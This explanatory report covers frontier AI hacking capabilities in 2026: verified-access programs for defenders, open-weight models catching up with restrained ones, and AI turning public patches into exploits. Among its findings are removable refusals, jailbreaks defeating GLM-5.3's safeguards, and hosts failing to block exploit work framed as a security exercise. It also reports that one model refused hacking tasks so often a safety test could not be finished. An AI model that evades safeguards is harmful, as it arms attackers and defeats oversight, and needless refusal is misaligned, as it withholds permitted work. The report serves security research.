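| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals who do security work | Testing firms and in-house teams that specialize in simulated attacks | Organizations that test critical systems, such as power grids |
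| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorized break-ins, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a paid account and government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm must show evidence such as professional accreditation or credit for a publicly listed vulnerability. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, although existing Glasswing members move to that level without a new review.

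Verified users still face restrictions. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level, and can withdraw access if it sees policy violations. It normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and by default people review what the automated checks flag. Some organizations are exempt from data retention when they use the program for internal work.

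OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes it as giving qualifying defenders tiered access to models, including GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is enhanced for security work. OpenAI favored wider distribution with safeguards that vary by tier, while Anthropic began with a small group. Anthropic's October program is much closer to OpenAI's approach.

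OpenAI followed in May with Daybreak, which combines its models, its coding agent Codex and security partners' products. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai*, a copy of a report by The Verge, says that Daybreak uses both GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber and a specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber. AllMind AI's *Daybreak Is OpenAI's Response To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* adds ordinary GPT-5.5 as a third option and lists code review, malware analysis and patch testing among the uses. It names as partners Cloudflare, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Oracle and Akamai, two of which were also launch members of Glasswing.

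### Stolen keys

Verified access gives defenders an advantage only if attackers can't use it too. At least a few unauthorized parties got access to Mythos within about a month of Glasswing's launch, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev. Every new member adds accounts that an attacker could steal, and these are especially attractive because the developer has loosened their safeguards.

In the OpenCode breach, thieves stole keys that worked like passwords and used them to run up charges of hundreds of dollars on some customers' accounts, and over $1,000 on a few, before providers blocked the keys or customers replaced them. If one of those keys had belonged to a verified penetration tester, the thief could also have asked an AI model for exploits.

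Anthropic has tightened its rules to make such theft harder. Members with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 they can no longer use long-lived keys, and their authentication must resist phishing. Teams with higher levels of access also need background checks and devices that their organization controls. These rules apply ordinary hardening to the model's users. But organizations attest to their own compliance, and if a thief got into an account exempt from data retention, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to examine.

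### Slow approvals

Two days is a long wait during an intrusion, even if it is quick for a background check. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July, and intruders take an average of 34 minutes to start moving through a network, according to ReliaQuest. A company that applies after discovering an intruder will probably have to respond without the access. Even after approval, many organizations have to assign the access internally, and customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days. Anthropic's published targets include no exception for organizations under attack.

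Defenders therefore need to enroll before an incident, just as Hugging Face recommends having an open-weight model ready. Enrolling might have helped Hugging Face in July, but only partly, because the program covered Opus but not Fable at the time. Anthropic warns that approved users may still find some permitted work blocked.

Even an approved organization can lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Red Hot Cyber reported that all Glasswing members lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic took both models offline to comply with the US government's order. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, even a weaker one.

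### Does gating favor large firms?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets the two companies influence which defenders can use the best tools. Several of Glasswing's launch members, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access also helps them compete against smaller vendors that didn't get it. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the first group given access was heavily weighted towards large American firms, although much of the world's critical digital infrastructure is elsewhere.

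Giving large firms access can also help smaller organizations, because they use those firms' software. The hospital from the ransomware example can't repair Windows or the Linux kernel, so it benefits if Microsoft and the Linux Foundation find the flaws before attackers do. If Anthropic could choose only 50 organizations, it was sensible to choose those whose patches reach the most people. But those patches won't fix the hospital's own badly configured accounts, and the hospital still lacks a model that will read malware during an attack.

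In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. Opening Defense Access to individuals helps reach more of them, as does a lower price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing members were due to pay for Mythos Preview.

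Still, a small hospital may have nobody who could use the model even if it were free. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that such organizations need finished tools that suit their systems, as well as people to install them, and that neither company has a concrete strategy for this. They cite a US government program that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals, and they propose sending engineers to work alongside local staff. For now, the hospital could more realistically rely on a security contractor, who would use the model and deliver finished reports or repairs. Under Anthropic's rules, the contractor needs separate approval, which takes about a week, to do work for clients.

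An application process also excludes some people on purpose. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting organizations, including doubts about their identity and the risk that a government could compel them to hand over access. It also calls for more caution with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These precautions are reasonable, but they will exclude some honest defenders because of where they live or because they have little paperwork.

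The broader case for gating is that it can buy time even if it doesn't stop every attacker. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle and a critic of gating, gives the strongest version of this argument she can. The best state hackers already have advanced capabilities, so the concern is the much larger number of people who could suddenly do similar things. Access controls can slow the spread of these capabilities and make attacks more expensive. Ee and Kraprayoon compare gating to a pandemic lockdown, which is useful if people spend the time making and distributing vaccines. They concede that gating delays the benefits of new models and makes developers' claims about those models harder to check.

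Baloo thinks the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Attackers can choose from many tools without going through procurement, while security teams are always short of people and time. She compares the restrictions to the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. The comparison is imperfect because programmers outside the United States could write their own encryption software from published mathematics, whereas a criminal gang can't build a model like Mythos from a description. Her argument becomes much stronger once the gang can download a model that good.

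## How soon do open-weight models match restrained ones?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was nearly as good at hacking. Anthropic's restraint had given defenders a little under five months before attackers could run a similar model without anyone monitoring their use.

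### What a developer gives up with the weights

Monitoring, classifiers and bans work on the developer's servers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model never contacts those servers, so the developer can't read the request, block it or ban the user. The developer also can't repair weaknesses discovered later in that copy. When researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. If someone finds a similar weakness in GLM-5.3, Z.ai can publish a better version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it.

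An open-weight model's trained refusals are included in the download because they are part of its weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that refusal training is often easy to reverse this way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. Most criminals wouldn't need the skill to remove the refusals themselves, since they could download a copy that someone else had already altered.

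The size of these models makes them somewhat harder for criminals to use. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, so neither will run on an ordinary laptop. A gang would have to buy, rent or steal time on powerful servers. But AISI's costs for running such models, given below, are tiny compared with a typical ransom.

A developer can still delay a release, as Z.ai tried with GLM-5.3, or leave dangerous skills out of the model before publishing it, as Moonshot did with its latest model.

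### Measuring the preparation window

How much time restraint gives defenders depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and AISI measured this in two ways.

Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested particular skills such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest typically required ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese and open-weight, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

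AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attacker starts inside the network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that hadn't been among the best at hacking.

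AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines a shorter lag on short tasks with a longer one on a long attack. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 full-length runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts won't help with a step the model can't do at all, but they make a mediocre model useful to a gang with thousands of possible targets.

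In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Its Cyber ECI combines results from several benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI first built it from about fifteen, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores come from only a few benchmarks.

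Epoch's gap looks wider than AISI's at least partly because the two groups counted from different dates. AISI measured from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch counted back from mid-October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was roughly four to six months behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows that the lag depends on when it is measured. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a public closed model first reached the same score for general ability. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Defenders can use the lag at release to see how much warning they had last time, and the current lag to see how far an attacker with a downloaded model is behind the closed models now.

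| | Open-weight model | Matched closed models | Lag | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Release |
| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | Release |
| Barry and Lee, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Release |
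| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |

Raschka also counts only closed models the public could use, while Epoch includes Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders had. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Another study compared models by how long the tasks they could complete would take human experts. It found that GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai, which cites Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI.

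Open-weight models' lag in general ability isn't a reliable substitute for their lag in hacking ability, and it isn't clear which is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of four months for early 2026, shorter than Epoch's later estimate of the hacking lag. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the reverse for that model. GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but its hacking ability matched that of a model only four months older than itself.

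### Why the lag is longer for long attacks

Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose one model succeeds at 99% of individual steps and another at 95%. They would look almost equal on a test of single steps. But if an attack needs 32 steps in a row, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, the first model will finish 72% of the time and the second only 19%. Real models can often retry a failed step, which narrows the gap, but a model still can't finish the attack if there is one step it can't do at all.

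Kimi K3 completed many steps of a simulated attack but rarely finished it. AISI and CAISI tested the model together in July, before its weights were public. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable public closed models finished in six and seven.

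The difference was greater on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, which includes partial credit for progress towards an exploit. It never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code they like, while the leading models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

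GLM-5.3 did much better a month later, though it still gained less from extra time than the best closed model. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six on a timed test of developing attacks, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours added 25 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 66 for Mythos 5. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was behind the leading closed ones.

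AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because a competent criminal could supply the plan and give the model one short task at a time. For that person, the four-month lag is more relevant than the seven-month one. Writing in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) similarly thought that open-weight models couldn't yet run whole campaigns on request but were already speeding up expert users' work.

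Uren thought open-weight models had already caught up with restrained ones for ordinary break-ins. He describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who showed little skill of his own but used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren believes the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a personal computer. Having time to prepare before open-weight models catch up matters most for rarer abilities, such as finding new flaws and building complex exploits for them.

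### How quickly a window can close

AISI warned in July that its estimate might not hold for the most recent advances. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and no open-weight model had yet shown a comparable increase.

Z.ai narrowed the gap with Mythos 5 within weeks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's launch remarks, which said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a huge body of text. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits.

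Testing an open-weight model on the day of its release doesn't show how capable it could later become. Z.ai took about two months to make GLM-5.2 much better at hacking. Few criminal gangs have the expertise or computing power to do that, but a government might, and it could start from the weights that are already public.

### Leaving the hacking skills out

Moonshot did the opposite with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads all open-weight models in Raschka's comparison. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and practice environments while keeping its general coding skills. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this part of the announcement unusually frank about measuring a model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reducing it before release. K3.1 Pro's short lag in general ability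 is therefore an especially poor guide to its hacking ability. The AISI and Epoch estimates both predate the release of its weights.

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, a missing skill is harder to undo than a refusal, because an attacker has to train the model further to add the skill, while removing a refusal exposes a skill the model already has. But Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, whose weights are already public, so everything K3 can do is still available to attackers.

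Moonshot's stated aim is also narrow. It wants to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It could keep to that and still publish a model that matched the best closed ones, which would end the window defenders have to prepare.

### Z.ai's safeguards and the two-week delay

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to work as an agent and develop an exploit. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the user doesn't state a malicious aim.

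The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That willingness to comply had also made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face.

These results are for GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact. CAISI describes them as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because someone running it privately can remove the refusals.

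Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practice in controlled environments. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*).

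Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It then published the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai can still screen and monitor people who use its own service, but a private copy comes with only the trained refusals. The company acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control what others did with the weights.

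*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but CAISI, which has no such interest, had found similar gaps in GLM-5.2.

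Two weeks may be enough for a software maker to repair some of the flaws that testers report, but most customers need longer to install the repairs, often more than a month even when attackers are already using the flaw. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. That help continues after the model's release, but attackers can then use the same model to search the same code.

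The longer window, which began with Mythos Preview in April, was also very unequal. Glasswing's first members had almost five months with a Mythos-class model before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Organizations outside the program had to wait for Fable 5 in June, which left them about eleven weeks, minus the time that model was offline. Fable 5 also blocked much of the work that professional testers do. The hospital from the ransomware example probably used neither model, so the window helped it only if its suppliers found flaws, wrote patches and got them to its staff in time.

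### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

People disagree about how much harm follows once open-weight models match a restrained one. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Three days later Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected it to give attackers new exploits for essentially all software, and predicted chaos.

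Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thought the release of GLM-5.3 was a test of these fears. In August he called the model "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities", according to traeai. But in early October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, he saw little public evidence of much change. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden leap in risk. He also argued that the people raising the alarm had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that was likely to be wrong.

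A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed within weeks, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by what he had written, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies work with software. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe, and called Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the others.

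Lambert's original argument has a weakness regardless of the October attacks. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos-class models to find flaws. A release in April would have given attackers the same abilities before any of that work. The quiet September may mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the preparation helped, and Lambert's evidence can't distinguish between the two.

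A month was also a short test, because a gang that downloads a model still has to find a flaw, build an exploit and choose victims, who may not discover the intrusion for weeks. Lambert himself points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone with a Firefox exploit, such as the one Epoch built with GLM-5.3, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

October's rise in disclosures doesn't prove the other side's case either. It came partly from defenders finding flaws and publishing fixes, and attackers haven't necessarily used the disclosed flaws. To blame open-weight models for a particular attack, investigators would also need to know which model the attacker used, if any. That is hard to establish when the model ran on the attacker's own machine and no provider has a record.

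Lambert argues more broadly that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, cites his company's use of GLM-5.2 and believes that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, so giving both the same model helps the gang first.

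Both have a point, because Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during an attack, and few hospitals have such engineers. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but argue that it significantly increases what malicious actors can do.

Uren thinks that dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors, and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. GLM-5.3 supports his forecast that powerful models will spread, but he gives too little weight to the delay. Five months is long enough for Microsoft or the Linux Foundation to repair many flaws, even if it's too short for most of their users to install the fixes.

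By early December 2026, the societal breakdown that Lambert thought people were predicting had not happened. At the end of October, he wrote that the chaos was still confined to companies running large digital products, but that this could change. His own forecast of an acceleration has held up better so far than the forecast of disaster. Still, "more or less fine" was too mild a description for the companies under attack and the incident responders who were by then struggling to keep up.

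## Can flaws be fixed before attackers use them?

During the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, finding flaws was no longer the slow part of making software safer. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that progress on software security now depended on how quickly people could check, report and patch the flaws AI had found.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a model finds a possible flaw in an open-source program for opening medical images, and a supplier has built that program into a system at the hospital from the ransomware example. Models also report flaws that aren't real, so someone has to reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. For Glasswing's open-source findings, six outside security firms do most of this work. They then check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the program's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers.

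The maintainers write a fix, test it and release a new version. Under the software industry's usual convention, whoever found the flaw publishes the details after 90 days. This puts pressure on slow maintainers, but the details can come out before a fix does. If the maintainers release a fix within the 90 days, the finder usually waits about 45 days after the release to publish, so that users have time to install it. In this example, the supplier also has to put the new version into its imaging system, and the hospital's staff then have to install the update.

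Most of the time it takes to fix a flaw is spent waiting for people to patch it and install the update. In May, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. That average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched. Installing the updates takes even longer. The median in Verizon's data was 43 days, even for flaws that attackers were already using.

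### What happened to Glasswing's findings

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

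Anthropic separately estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported at the maintainers' request without checking them first, so they aren't all among the 1,094.

The latest figures, from a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November, cover flaws of every severity, so they aren't comparable with the 530 and the 75. The dashboard's figures from May are a fairer baseline. Coopersmith (2026) recorded them at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list.

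| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched more than six times as many flaws as in May, and the share of reported flaws they had patched doubled. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled.

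In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most maintainers were still early in their 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days for everything reported by 22 May had run out by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Some of the rest were false alarms or duplicates, but overload seems to explain much of the shortfall.

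VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. The security company counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and calls this a staggering failure. But it took the 217 from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard's total is 629. Between early September and November, VulnCheck saw 15 new fixes in the ledger, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 from the 421 that VulnCheck itself had reported in September. Dividing the fixes by all the findings is also unfair to maintainers, who can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the critique with Anthropic's figures and found that part of it holds up and part rests on a misreading. He adds that neither count includes the flaws that companies like Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly patched in their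 own products.

VulnCheck's complaint about wasted work is stronger. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates of its other findings and withdrawn 419 more. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three totals, including the number of flaws reported, fell between October and November because many reported findings were duplicates, so maintainers had probably received reports of some flaws more than once.

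Anthropic has also started passing more of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. Projects can now sign up for OSS Scanner, a free service that sends them the models' reports without human review (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This removes the wait for review before reports are sent, but may leave maintainers with a longer queue of reports to check.

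Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted, Stenberg rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, while nine still awaited a decision. By November, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Curl's results don't directly contradict that figure, because it leaves out findings the firms didn't review and includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers choose not to fix. Curl is also just one project. Still, a maintainer who has to reject about three reports for every flaw confirmed has less time to write patches.

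Repairs go faster when the same organization finds the flaw and owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to companies repairing their own code, without going through volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

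It's hard to say how many attacks this repair work prevented. VulnCheck links 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used, which it sees as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number could also be low because flaws were patched early or because attackers still had easier ways in.

### How a published fix reveals a flaw

A fix protects the people who install it, but it can also help attackers target those who haven't. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and work out what the flaw was.

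In open-source software, attackers can start using a fix to find the flaw before users can update, because programmers often put the fix into the public code before they release the version that contains it. The time between a fix becoming visible in public code and users receiving it is called the patch gap. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mozilla tries to hide its fixes by describing them as ordinary improvements. That works only if nobody examines every change closely, and a model can examine all of them. With closed software like Windows, outsiders normally see a fix only when the update comes out, and then only in compiled form.

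Turning a fix into an exploit used to take scarce specialists a long time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much of that delay remains.

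Researchers gave six Claude models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The models could see each code change, the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating, but not the private bug reports, and they had no internet access. They first had to trigger each flaw, which meant crashing the old version but not the fixed one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for only two.

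Next, the models had to turn the crash into a working exploit. Mythos Preview built eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each.

The researchers then tested the models on 21 fixes for flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models did not have the kernel's source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It also built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model built a complete exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close.

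These exploits are only parts of an attack. The Firefox tests used one component in isolation, so an attacker would still have to get past the rest of the browser's protections. The Windows exploits only help someone who already has access to the machine, like the gang with the receptionist's account. Anthropic ran the models with their safeguards off, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. But building the exploit used to be the step that depended most on rare expertise, and its cost is now well within a ransomware gang's budget.

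Defenders can't match that speed. For the Firefox fixes in the study, the median gap between publication and release was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in less than an hour, 18 days before the release containing the fix. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which Xiao and colleagues consider fairly quick, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organization's computers and doesn't force them to restart until day 11.

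The study also casts doubt on the common practice of using Microsoft's ratings to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one with the lowest rating. Microsoft assumes human attackers in its ratings, so a hospital that relies on the ratings may postpone the wrong updates.

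Models have improved since. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and developed 948 working exploits (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

### The same attack with a model anyone can download

Attackers don't need a restrained model to exploit the patch gap. In October, researchers at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 can do it too (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Their experiment was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. For each new version of Firefox, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only information that was public on the day of release. The model had to find fixes that hadn't yet reached users and build a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

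GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Unlike Anthropic's tests, these targeted the whole browser, so the model had to get past several layers of protection. In the attacks on the most recent versions, it combined a flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished one. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

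Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had spent more than $100,000 in total, including on early experiments and a realistic test environment. A gang might not need to spend that much, but it would need more than $1,000 to start from nothing. The low cost per attack matters most to an attacker who plans to attack repeatedly, because the preparation is mostly a one-time expense while new versions keep coming.

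No company that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked or refused any of the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. So the safeguards failed even where a provider could have monitored the requests.

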